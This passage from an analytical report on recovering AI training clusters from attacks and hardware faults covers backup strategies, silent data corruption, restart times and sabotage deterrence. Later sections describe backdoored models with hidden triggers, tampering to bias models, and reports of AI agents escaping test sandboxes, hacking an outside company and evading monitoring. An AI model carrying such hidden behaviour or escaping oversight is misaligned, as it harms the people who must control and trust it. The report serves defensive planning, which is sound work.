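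An *immutable copy* deals with this problem because the storage system won't let anyone change or delete it before a set date. At Kyoto, a one-month lock on the backups of all 14 groups would have left plenty of time to find the fault. The drawback is that the owner can't reclaim the space early. Saving a Llama-sized checkpoint every two hours and locking each one for 30 days would take up 1.75 petabytes, less than 1% of the storage on Meta's cluster. A company that urgently wanted to destroy a dangerous model would also have to wait for the lock to expire.

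A lock can fail without any visible sign if someone sets it up wrongly or an administrator can shorten it. Staff can check by trying to delete a locked test file, which should be impossible. The lock doesn't protect against fire, and it may not survive the closure of the account that pays for the storage.

An *offline copy* has no network connection, so a purely digital attack can't reach it while it stays disconnected. An offline copy kept in another building would have saved most of the data in all four cases. Writing a full Llama 3.1 405B checkpoint to a hard drive at 250 megabytes a second takes about five and a half hours. Someone then has to disconnect the drive, store it securely and bring in the next one.

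The main drawback of offline copies is that they can be out of date. The Asia Business Daily reports that the Korean data centre made offline backups at the end of each month. If those had been the only copies to survive the fire on 26 September, the government would have lost nearly four weeks of changes. An offline drive can also fail without anyone noticing until someone tries to read it.

### Slower deletion and separate keys

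*Delayed deletion* gives the owner time to notice a deletion before the data is gone. When someone deletes a checkpoint, the system hides it but keeps the data for a fixed period, and several people must approve any request to erase it sooner. The deletions at Code Spaces took 12 hours and those at Kyoto took 43, so a three-day hold would have outlasted both.

Software on a training cluster deletes old checkpoints all day, so requiring human approval for every deletion would be impractical. The software can schedule these routine deletions itself, as long as each one takes effect after a delay that no one person can shorten. If a project saves a checkpoint every half hour and keeps each one for a week after scheduling its deletion, the 336 extra copies take up about 1.6 petabytes.

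UniSuper's case shows how such a rule can miss a deletion. Its private cloud expired under a setting that nobody knew about, and UniSuper learned of the deletion only afterwards, although Google Cloud describes a combination of recoverable deletion, advance notice and human involvement as one of its strong safeguards. The delay has to cover expiry dates, unpaid bills and automatic clean-up as well as requests from users. The safeguard may be weakening if the list of exceptions keeps growing or if the same two people give every approval.

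*Keeping keys separately* would not have prevented any of the four losses. At Code Spaces, the intruder reportedly could not get into the machines without the private keys, but could still carry out the deletions. Keys matter more to a laboratory that keeps encrypted backups, as advised earlier. If the only key is in the same account as the backups, anyone who controls that account can make every copy useless, even one on a disconnected drive, by deleting one small file.

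Keeping the key elsewhere removes that weakness, but it requires secure hardware and slows recovery, because the staff who hold the key, or parts of it, have to be available. A missing key causes no trouble until somebody needs to decrypt a backup, so the test must begin with fetching the key from where it is actually kept.

### Timing a full restore

Restore tests find faults that the other safeguards hide. The committee plans to require every agency that has a disaster recovery system to run a realistic recovery drill at least once a year. It is following the example of Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned company that cut the power to its own headquarters without warning to see whether its backup site could take over within its four-hour target. The company told the committee that such drills depend on senior management's support because they interrupt normal service.

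Measuring recovery time matters because it varies widely. South Korea's health insurer told the committee that its standby system takes an average of 1.5 hours to start, but it allows four weeks or more for recovery from offsite backups alone. An organisation that had only checked that its backup files existed would not know which figure was closer to its own recovery time.

Training projects test their newest checkpoints with every restart, but this doesn't test the copies at another site or on a disconnected drive, which are the ones they would need after a severe attack.

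A useful test would load one of those copies onto clean machines, without using the main administrator account, and train for a few steps to see whether the results match the original run. Excluding the main account matters because Code Spaces could have passed an ordinary restore test the day before the attack, when its backups were still there and the account still worked.

A small group of machines is enough to check the files, the keys and the instructions, but not to measure how long the full cluster would take to load the checkpoint. At the cloud price used above, 100,000 chips cost about $1.1 million an hour, so a project can save money by running the full test during a stop it has already planned.

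Secrecy can hinder outside checks. The Korea Times reports that the fire service decided to inspect the Daejeon data centre five months before the fire, but an official there refused because the server rooms were a security zone. An AI laboratory that restricts access to its weights has similar reasons to turn inspectors away, so it may need to clear a few people in advance to test its backups without being able to copy the weights.

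## When the damage is saved along with the model

Even an offline or immutable copy doesn't help if the checkpoint was already corrupt when the project saved it. The project then needs a *clean checkpoint*, one saved before the corruption began. The rollback loss depends on how long the staff take to notice the problem and how far back their checkpoints go, and saving every five minutes instead of every hour makes almost no difference to it.

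### How far back a project can go

Suppose that corruption goes unnoticed for $D$ days, and that the project makes a long-term checkpoint every $s$ days and deletes it after $R$ days. If $R$ is at least $D + s$, a clean checkpoint always remains, and

$$D \le \text{rollback loss} \le D + s$$

If $R$ is shorter than $D$, every remaining checkpoint is corrupt, and the project has to restart from the beginning or from an archived milestone.

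In the earlier example of a 29-day run on 100,000 chips, the staff might discover on day 25 that something has been corrupting the model since day 15. If the project saves a checkpoint every half hour and keeps each one for 48 hours, all 96 of its checkpoints are corrupt and it must repeat all 25 days. If it also keeps one checkpoint a day for a month, it can go back to day 14 or 15 and repeat only 10 to 11 days.

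The table shows how the loss changes if the corruption started earlier or later, with discovery still on day 25.

| Time before anyone notices | Training to repeat with 48 hours of checkpoints | Training to repeat with one a day for 30 days as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | about 1 day | about 1 day |
| 3 days | 25 days | 3 to 4 days |
| 10 days | 25 days | 10 to 11 days |
| 20 days | 25 days | 20 to 21 days |
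| Storage needed | 467 terabytes | up to 612 terabytes |

The first project's loss jumps from two days to the whole run as soon as the corruption is more than 48 hours old.

The 30 daily checkpoints take up 146 terabytes, which costs about $3,600 a month to store at an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month. Renting the cluster costs about $1.1 million an hour at the cloud price used earlier, so a month of storage costs as much as 12 seconds of training. In the ten-day example, keeping the old checkpoints saves 14 to 15 days of training, or roughly $380 million, so it would clearly be worthwhile even if storage cost ten times as much. A sparser schedule of seven daily and four weekly checkpoints needs only 53 terabytes, but the newest clean checkpoint could then be up to a week older than the corruption.

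### How long accidental corruption goes unnoticed

The best evidence on detection time comes from silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong results without an error message. Error-correcting memory catches many mistakes in stored data, but it can't catch those a chip makes while calculating (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*).

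Such faults are rare on any one chip but common in a large cluster. In its *Gemini* report, Google expected them to affect training every week or two. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every 19 hours on 100,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure.

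One faulty GPU can damage the whole model because the cluster averages the gradients from all its groups of chips. If 128 groups should each get about 0.001 for a particular weight, but a fault turns one group's value into 1,000, the average is about 7.8. That is nearly 8,000 times too large, and every machine applies the same wrong update. Training software usually limits the size of each update, which reduces the damage from extreme errors, but smaller errors pass through. All the copies of the model still match, so comparing them does not expose the error. Wan and colleagues note that the averaging also hides which machine caused it.

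This is partly why the ByteDance case described earlier took more than eight hours of offline stress testing. The fault also appeared only with certain number formats, and not every time. When simpler checks can't resolve a case, ByteDance now repeats part of the job on groups of machines. With 24 machines, for example, the system forms six groups of four and notes which group gives wrong results. It then regroups the machines and repeats the test, and the faulty machine is the only one in both failing groups. The method works only if the fault reappears during the test, and some faults rarely do. On one GPU that Lei and colleagues studied, only one of 50 identical training runs went wrong.

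The *loss*, the measure of prediction error that engineers watch during training, is an unreliable sign of corrupted weights. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran identical training on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. During pre-training, the loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones. One faulty machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift too.

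The drift mostly did little harm. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the one from a healthy machine. Reordering the training data would have changed the answers at least as much. But one model's loss jumped near the end of training, and it scored zero on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%. On two other machines, the jump came earlier and training recovered.

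In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and compared ways to detect such devices. The table combines their results with those of Lei and colleagues, who tested eight machines.

| Method | Faulty devices caught | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A common GPU stress test | 20% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Watching the loss and the size of the gradients | 25% | Zheng and colleagues |
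| Vendor diagnostics, on machines that had passed screening | 25% (2 of 8) | Lei and colleagues |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Checking the optimizer's running values against limits | 50% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Replaying the real workload and comparing results | 100% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Continuous spot checks during training | 100% (8 of 8) | Lei and colleagues |

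The two perfect scores cover only devices that engineers already knew to be faulty. When Zheng and colleagues injected errors, their replay method caught 91% of them. Lei and colleagues later found one more faulty GPU that their spot checks had missed.

In the same injection test, watching the loss caught 16% of the errors, after an average of 127 steps, or about 42 minutes at 20 seconds a step. So watching the loss tends to catch an error within the hour or not at all. An average detection time leaves out the errors it misses, which matter most for deciding how long to keep checkpoints.

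Testing the hardware before a run doesn't catch every fault. Only a quarter of the faults that Zheng and colleagues traced appeared before the GPU entered service, and 40% appeared about a year later. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that passed every offline test after a reboot and began corrupting results again a month later.

Other experiments suggest that the most noticeable errors aren't always the most harmful. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into small language models. Some errors made the loss jump but faded as training continued, while others barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Altenbernd and colleagues found that many faults left the loss close to normal, even though the weights had changed in every affected run.

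In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent hardware defects in 7,664 training runs. The models tolerated rare errors, but some kinds of defect made training fail even at moderate error rates. All these simulations used models far smaller than frontier models, and Altenbernd and colleagues injected errors more often than real hardware produces them.

### Lowering performance and planting hidden behaviour

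Accidental faults occur at random, but a person who tampers with a model has a purpose, such as making it worse or making it misbehave only in particular situations.

If performance drops enough, developers can see it in the loss, benchmark scores and comparisons with earlier models, all of which they already track. The studies of faulty hardware give a rough idea of how much damage these measures miss. They may underestimate how much a careful attacker could hide, because the attacker would try to keep the measures within their normal range, while hardware faults are accidental.

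Hidden behaviour is harder to find because the model can do well on every ordinary test. If it misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a random set of 10,000 test prompts has a 1% chance of including a prompt that triggers the behaviour.

Further training may not remove the behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a certain cue was present, and the behaviour survived standard safety training.

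Investigators do better when they have access to the model's weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a concealed aim. The three teams with that access found the aim, and the team that could only send the model questions did not. A developer has the same access as the successful teams, but its staff may have no reason to look for a hidden aim.

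In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium warned that attackers could also bias a model by altering the firmware and software on the machines that run it, as Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*. One of its examples is a model that starts to write a specific kind of insecure code. Such a change might affect only the running copy, in which case the owner could reload the intact stored weights on trustworthy machines without losing any training. If the same kind of tampering affected the machines that train the model, the damage would be saved in the checkpoints.

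The two aims also delay a project in different ways. Lowering performance wastes training for as long as it continues, and the project has to repeat that training. Planting hidden behaviour need not slow the run, but it can cause a delay once somebody discovers or suspects it, because the owners may then refuse to use anything they trained after the suspected date of tampering. Delaney suggests that even a false claim of tampering could have this effect. If the tampering affected only post-training, the project can keep the pre-trained model and repeat much less work.

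### Can the damage be large and still go unnoticed?

There is a good argument that damage saved in a model's checkpoints usually can't delay a project without being noticed. An attack causes a delay only if it makes the model bad enough for its owners to repeat the training, and damage that large should be obvious in their measurements.

The arithmetic supports this for lowered performance. If tampering wastes a share $x$ of the training, a run that would have taken $T$ days needs $T/(1-x)$ days to reach the same quality. Wasting 10% of the 29-day run delays it by about three days. To delay it by six months, Delaney's threshold, the tampering would have to waste 86% of the work, which no competent team would overlook. The results of Ma and colleagues also support this, since most of the corruption that left the loss unchanged had little effect on the quality of the finished models.

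A measurement can show that something is wrong without showing the cause. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for software bugs before they suspect the hardware. In one case, they started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in six of them, at different steps each time, while others ran normally. A consistent software bug would have caused the jump at the same step in every run. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) traces similar occasional jumps in the loss, on other hardware, to a single faulty GPU.

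Diagnosis can take more resources than the repeated training. Zheng and colleagues estimate both for faults that occur at different rates, assuming engineers use an older method of replaying the job.

| How often the fault shows | Corrupt checkpoints | Repeated training, as a share of the run | Computing spent on diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | at most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 1 step in 100 | about 1 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
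| 1 step in 1,000 | at least 1 | 1.51% | 29% |
| 1 step in 10,000 | at least 10 | 1.51% | 290% |

(The 1.51% in the last row looks too low. The first two rows imply that each lost step amounts to about a thousandth of a percent of the run, so 10,000 lost steps should amount to about 10%.) For the rarest fault in the table, finding one bad GPU by this method would take almost three times as much computing as training the model. A project would rather replace every suspect machine.

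An attack that works by making the model worse probably can't set training back by much more than the time it takes someone to notice and diagnose the problem. This argument doesn't cover hidden behaviour, which can matter a great deal without lowering any score. It could stay in the model until the end of the run and force the model's owners to go back to whatever they saved before it appeared.

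### Keeping checkpoints long enough

The first defence is to keep checkpoints from regular intervals for longer than corruption is likely to stay hidden. For a run of a month or two, that can mean keeping one from each day until the model has been in use for some time. Deletion locks protect these checkpoints from an intruder who wants to force a full restart.

The staff also need to find out which checkpoints are clean. If training is *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs always give exactly the same result, they can load an old checkpoint on healthy machines, repeat the steps that followed and compare the results with the original record. If the corruption affected every step from a certain date, each test halves the range of possible dates, and about five tests are enough to search 30 daily checkpoints.

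An intermittent fault takes much longer to find. If it affects one step in 1,000, the staff must repeat about 3,000 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At 20 seconds a step on the full cluster, each test would take about 17 hours. Going back a few extra days may be quicker than finding out exactly when the fault began.

Deterministic training requires the software to do arithmetic in a fixed order, because computers round their results and a different order can give a slightly different answer. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues measured that deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, and they say it cut debugging time by 70%.

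### Repeating a sample of the work

Repeating some steps during the run finds corruption sooner, and Google already does this. *Gemini 2.5* reports that finding a faulty machine in earlier large runs could take many hours and force the team to repeat many steps. The newer system immediately repeats any step with odd measurements and compares the results from each chip, which identifies a faulty chip within a few minutes. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. That is about one in every 6,700 steps of the run.

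A check that starts with odd measurements will miss corruption that leaves the measurements normal. Choosing steps at random avoids this problem. If corruption affects a share $r$ of the steps and the project repeats a random share $q$ on different machines, the average wait before a check catches it is

$$\text{steps until detection} = \frac{1}{r \times q}$$

Suppose the project repeats 1% of its steps to check them. If corruption affects every step, the project would catch it after about 100 steps on average, or 33 minutes. If it affects one step in 100, the average time to detection is 2.3 days, and if it affects one in 1,000, it is 23 days. A month of daily checkpoints would cover the average detection time in all three cases, whereas 48 hours of checkpoints would cover it only in the first.

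Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare group of machines that repeats the work of a different group at each step. In a cluster with 20 groups, this would require about 5% more computing and check each group once every 20 steps on average.

Checking only parts of a step adds less overhead. Lei and colleagues' system uses calculations that training software already performs twice, and adds quick arithmetic checks on a sample of the others. It slowed ByteDance's production jobs by 0.86%. Xia and colleagues' system repeats the calculations whose errors are hardest to detect later, and they report an overhead of 1.65% on one small model and 6.76% on another.

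In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek asks chip makers to take on more of this work by providing diagnostic tools that customers can run themselves and built-in checksums, which are short values that reveal when data has changed.

### Signed records and independent evaluation

Repeating a calculation can't reveal tampering with the code or the training data, because the same altered inputs give the same wrong result every time. A project needs a record of the code and data it meant to use. Before training starts, software can calculate a *hash* of each data file and code version, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. A responsible staff member then signs the list of hashes with a key that isn't on the training cluster. Anyone can later recalculate the hashes to check whether a file differs from the approved version.

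If the project also signs every change to the code and data during the run, the signed record can narrow down when the corruption started, and therefore which checkpoints are clean. The record takes up almost no space. But a signature proves only that a file hasn't changed since somebody approved it. If the file was already bad, or the person who signed it was working for the attacker, the signature will still be valid.

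In an independent evaluation, a separate team loads a checkpoint on machines that the training staff don't manage and runs tests that those staff haven't seen. If the model behaves differently there than on the developer's machines, one set of machines may be altering its answers, as in Eclypsium's warning. Running the same tests on each long-term checkpoint can also show roughly when a behaviour first appeared.

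No set of tests can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. Evaluators are more likely to find such behaviour if they have access to the weights and training data, but each person given that access is another person a thief could bribe or trick.

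## Restarting the cluster and trusting it again

A clean checkpoint is useful only on machines that work and that the staff trust. After an ordinary breakdown, a cluster usually meets both conditions within minutes. After a serious intrusion, the staff may need days to rebuild the systems and weeks to check them, which is usually much longer than it takes to repeat the training lost since the last checkpoint.

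### Where the time goes in an ordinary restart

Standard training software restarts in several steps, one after another. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed each step in *FFTrainer*. The surviving machines may wait ten minutes for a reply from the failed one before timing out. The replacement machine then takes some minutes to download a package with the training software, and more to install anything the package lacks. Next, all the machines reconnect to each other, and then each process loads its share of the checkpoint.

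Reopening the connections can take the longest. Zhao and colleagues cite a case in which it took 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs, about five times as long as Meta's customised software needs for 98,000 GPUs. FFTrainer stores the complete software package on every machine in advance, then loads the model while opening only the connections that training needs. On 128 GPUs, this cut recovery from about 1,000 seconds to 29.

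ByteDance uses two other shortcuts. When engineers change the training code but keep the same machines, an *in-place update* replaces the code and leaves the rest of the software environment running. The usual alternative is to release all the machines and queue the whole job again. Wan and colleagues timed both methods over five code changes.

| GPUs in the job | Queueing the whole job again | In-place update |
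|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 454 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 4,096 | 545 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 8,192 | 635 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 16,384 | 768 seconds | 65 seconds |

The in-place update was about 11 times as fast on average, and its advantage grew with the size of the job.

The other shortcut is to keep spare machines ready to replace broken ones. ByteDance keeps a few that have already passed health checks and have the software installed, and leaves them in a low-power mode until a job needs them. These spares made recovery up to 10.87 times as fast.

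*Leto* describes a system that keeps a second training process ready on the same GPUs, so the job doesn't have to move to another machine. It holds the model's current state in memory that survives if the main process crashes. The comparison system, which already had checkpoints in memory and a prepared spare, took 88 seconds to recover a job on 64 GPUs, with 35 seconds spent on set-up and loading and 53 on repeating lost work. Across the models tested, Leto's method was 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best alternative.

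These savings add up over a long run. If each of Llama 3's 466 stops had taken 768 seconds instead of 65, the run would have lost another 3.8 days. But saving 12 minutes would barely shorten a single ten-day outage.

After an intrusion, the staff may not be able to use any of the shortcuts, because each one keeps something from before the failure. An in-place update keeps the existing software environment. The prepared spares got their software from the same management system as the rest of the cluster, and Leto's method keeps the model and a waiting process in memory. If an intruder could have altered any of these, the staff have to erase it and start from something they trust.

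*Leto* divides failures by whether the same hardware can run the job again without a reset, repair or replacement. It cites a study on 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes alone fixed 73% of failures. A compromised machine would often count as able to run the job again, since its chips still work, but a sensible operator would not simply restart it.

After an accident, staff can also investigate while training continues. When a job hung at ByteDance, the system swapped in spares for a group of six machines that were behaving differently from the others, and training resumed. Engineers then tested the six machines in the background for several days, with almost no effect on the run, before they found that two had defective chips. An intruder with an administrator's account may have reached every machine in the cluster, so staff would have no obvious group to remove.

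### Four organisations that had to rebuild

No AI company has published an account of rebuilding a training cluster after a destructive attack, so the closest evidence comes from large organisations in other industries. In the table, the days run from the start of each attack.

| Organisation | Machines affected | Partial service | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, August 2012 | about 30,000 workstations | 11 days, for the main internal network services | about five months, by a consultant's account |
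| Maersk, June 2017 | about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs | a few days, for bookings | 10 days to reinstall the machines, nearly two months for the remaining work |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | thousands of virtual servers and PCs | 1 day, for some calls | 8 days, for customer services |
| Jaguar Land Rover, August 2025 | not published | 25 days for some business systems, 38 for the first factories | about 11 weeks, for normal production |

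"Full recovery" means something different in each row. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, announced on 26 August 2012 that it had cleaned its workstations and put them back into service. The consultant Chris Kubecka, who helped the company afterwards, later said that restoring a properly secured network took about five months. Both accounts can be true, since a company can resume most of its work long before it finishes securing its systems. Oil production continued throughout because it ran on separate networks.

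The malicious software NotPetya nearly erased the Danish shipping company Maersk's records of who may use which system, which would have been hard to rebuild. Maersk's network relied on about 150 *domain controllers*, the servers that hold these records. Each one copied its data to the others, so Maersk treated them as each other's backups. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees carried a hard drive to Britain by way of Nigeria.

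According to the same account, Maersk had three- to seven-day-old backups of most of its other servers. It therefore lost at most about a week of data on those servers, but reinstalling the machines took ten days, and some staff worked on the recovery for almost two months. The recovery would probably have taken even longer without the copy from Ghana. A training project should keep an offline copy of its account records as well as its checkpoints.

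Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, recovered fastest, even though the head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service said the attackers had wiped almost everything. He also said they had been inside the network since at least May 2023, seven months before the attack. If an AI laboratory found that an intruder had been present for that long, it might have to check every checkpoint and code change from those months. Kyivstar's customers waited eight days for normal service, but the company may have spent much longer checking its systems.

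Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its own systems when it discovered the attack. Its factories stopped production for more than five weeks. The company hasn't published how many machines the attackers damaged, so it is unclear how much of the stoppage was for repairs rather than caution.

These four attacks are among the best known of their kind partly because recovery was slow, so recovery from a typical attack is probably faster. They are still a fair comparison for a state's attempt to stop a rival's training, which would also aim to do as much damage as possible.

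### How a training cluster differs

A training cluster should be easier to rebuild than an office network. Maersk's chairman said in 2018 that the company had to reinstall 2,500 applications along with its servers and PCs. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 12,500 servers, most of them nearly identical and running the same few programs. Engineers can erase a server and install everything it needs from a *standard image*, a file containing a complete software set-up. If they can rebuild 500 servers at a time and each batch takes two hours, the whole cluster takes about 50 hours. The batch size and time are assumptions, but they suggest that reinstalling the servers would take days rather than months.

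The image has to be trustworthy. FFTrainer speeds up restarts by storing the image on every machine, but an intruder who controls the machines could alter those copies too. The project needs a copy that the intruder couldn't reach, or at least a signed record to check the image against. Reinstalling a server leaves its firmware in place, so the staff have to check that separately.

The harder part is rebuilding the services on which all the servers depend:

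- The *identity service* holds the accounts and decides what each person or program may do. It is the equivalent of Maersk's domain controllers.
- The *scheduler* assigns machines to jobs. ByteDance's recovery system also has a central controller that gives orders to a small program beside each job, so a clean server that rejoined a compromised controller could not stay clean for long.
- The *storage service* holds the checkpoints, the training data and often the images.
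- The *network managers* configure the switches. Wan and colleagues traced some hung jobs to faults in this software, with nothing wrong with the GPUs.

ByteDance's incident records give an idea of how heavily training depends on these services. Over three months, 2,280 incidents came from failures to connect to file systems or from errors in the company's distributed storage, and another 128 came from other outside services. Together, they made up about 4% of all incidents.

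The services may also depend on each other. The servers may need the storage service to fetch their images, the storage service may need the identity service to check who is asking, and the identity service may run on servers that need an image. Nobody notices this circular dependency in normal operation, because the services are never all down at once. After an attack, staff would have to break it by hand, probably by first setting up the identity service on a few separate machines. A team that has practised this may finish in a day or two, while one that discovers the dependency during the emergency could take a week or more.

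### What OpenAI's pauses suggest about clearance time

The best recent evidence on clearance time at an AI laboratory comes from OpenAI, which twice stopped important training work in 2026. Both times, it was responding to the behaviour of its own models rather than an outside attack, and nobody had destroyed its machines or checkpoints. The pauses therefore show how much caution can delay training, but they don't measure the damage an attacker can do.

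In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes OpenAI's response. OpenAI immediately paused research in which models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether it could resume.

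OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This pause received the most attention, but other work took longer to clear. On 18 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of jobs involving its new model Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI said that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays".

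In the second incident, on 20 September, an AI agent that should have had no internet access found a gap in the network restrictions during a search task and reached a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and the human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI blocked the gap at two layers.

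OpenAI first stopped only the affected training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It would not resume until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. Detecting the problem had taken less than 20 minutes, so nearly all the delay came from deciding when it was safe to continue.

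Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use. A thorough search like this can delay the restart, because staff have to fix and retest whatever they find, even flaws unrelated to the original incident.

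An earlier outside review by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes. Clearance ends when the people in charge judge the remaining risk acceptable, and outsiders may disagree.

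OpenAI also lost a training run to the pause. 北京商报 reports that the company decided not to restart the affected run and to begin a new one with more training against such behaviour. The old run's checkpoints were presumably intact, but the company no longer wanted the model they contained. The rollback loss was therefore the whole run, though OpenAI has not published how long that run had lasted.

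In a similar case, Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to 北京商报. Adding engineers may shorten the clearance, but it takes them away from other projects.

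Clearance after a real attack could take more or less time than these pauses. It could take longer because a skilled intruder would try to hide and might delete the logs, whereas OpenAI knew roughly what had happened and had records of its agents' actions. It could be quicker because OpenAI used the time to make lasting improvements that a company recovering from an attack might postpone, and because OpenAI was under public pressure to be careful. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes lawmakers and technical experts calling on AI companies to slow down.

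The pauses also delayed the company's overall work by less than their full length. Smaller training runs and tests continued during the August pause, and customers could still use ChatGPT in September. Staff who can't train the newest model can prepare data, improve code or run experiments that don't need the paused systems.

Some of the slowdown continues after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the model use it monitors. If that use accounts for half of a reinforcement learning run's computing, monitoring adds 10% to the total. On a fixed number of chips, a 30-day run would then take 33 days.

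### One incident in three parts

Suppose an intruder stops a large training run and damages the cluster's management software. The newest checkpoint is 30 minutes old and clean. The staff take five days to rebuild the cluster and another ten to become confident that the intruder has gone and the saved data are safe. The total delay is 15 days and 30 minutes, and the 30 minutes of training lost in the rollback account for 0.14% of it.

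The table changes one part of the incident at a time.

| Change | Rollback loss | Restart time | Clearance time | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 5 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| More frequent checkpoints | 5 minutes | 5 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Well-practised rebuilding | 30 minutes | 1 day | 10 days | 11 days |
| Faster investigation | 30 minutes | 5 days | 3 days | 8 days |
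| No clearance | 30 minutes | 5 days | none | 5 days |
| Newest clean checkpoint 20 days old | 20 days | 5 days | 10 days | 35 days |
| Three months' wait for new hardware | 30 minutes | 90 days | 10 days | 100 days |

Saving checkpoints more often shortens the delay by only 25 minutes, while preparing for the rebuild shortens it by four days and a faster investigation by a week. A project that already saves every half hour should therefore work next on trusted images, recovery drills and good records of who did what on the cluster.

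The rollback loss exceeds the other two parts combined only if the project has to repeat more than 15 days of training. That could happen if every copy were destroyed late in a run, or if corruption went unnoticed for more than two weeks. The safeguards in the previous two sections make both less likely, but no equally cheap safeguard removes the need to rebuild and check the cluster.

The parts can also overlap. If some staff investigate from the first day while others rebuild, the 15 days may shrink to 10. Staff can also return the cluster to work in stages. If half of the machines are ready after eight days and train at half the cluster's full speed until day 15, the project recovers three and a half days of training. This works only if the staff can keep the cleared machines separate from the rest.

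### Resuming before the checks are complete

A company doesn't have to wait for clearance. Renting 100,000 chips for fifteen days would cost about $400 million at the cloud price used earlier, so its managers have a strong reason to resume early and accept some risk.

Let $K$ be the number of days that clearance would take, $p$ the chance that the intruder still has access, and $L$ the number of days that a second incident would cost. Counting only time, the company should skip clearance if

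$$p \times L < K$$

Suppose $K$ is 10 days, and a second incident would waste 10 days of new training and require the same 15 days of rebuilding and checking, making $L$ 25 days. Skipping clearance then saves time on average if $p$ is below 40%. At 20%, it saves five days on average.

The company could lose less training time by resuming on the rebuilt machines while the investigation continues. It would treat the new training as provisional and keep the last checkpoint from before the restart. If the investigation finds nothing, it will not have delayed training. If there is a 20% chance of having to discard all ten days of provisional work, the expected loss is two days, compared with the ten lost by waiting.

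This calculation leaves out some serious risks. An intruder who still has access could steal the weights or plant hidden behaviour, and neither would count as lost time. Restarting can also destroy evidence that investigators need, unless they first copy the affected drives and logs. And training cannot continue provisionally if it is itself the danger. OpenAI faced this problem in September, because another agent might have found the same gap as soon as training resumed.

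The choice also depends on how the company plans to use the model. It might accept a 5% chance of hidden tampering in an experiment it plans to discard, but not in a model that will write its security software. It could finish training without clearance and do the checks before release, but that only postpones the delay.

### When the hardware itself is damaged

All of this assumes that the machines still work once the staff have reinstalled them. If they don't, restart time depends on how quickly the company can repair or replace them, as it would after an attack on the building or the chips. The South Korean data centre described earlier took 95 days to restore its last system, partly because it had to buy new equipment.

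A few damaged machines would matter little, because prepared spares could replace them in about a minute. If an attack disabled 10% of a cluster, the company could continue training on the other 90%, and a run that needed 29 days on the full cluster would take about 32. The whole project would have to wait for replacements only if most of the machines were unusable.

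## From time lost to lead lost: what this means for deterrence by sabotage

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project wants to stop the rival from getting too far ahead. A 15-day delay, the total in the worked incident above, would wipe out a lead of two weeks but make little difference to a lead of a year. The strength of the threat of a digital attack therefore depends on how long the delay would be compared with the rival's lead.

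### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

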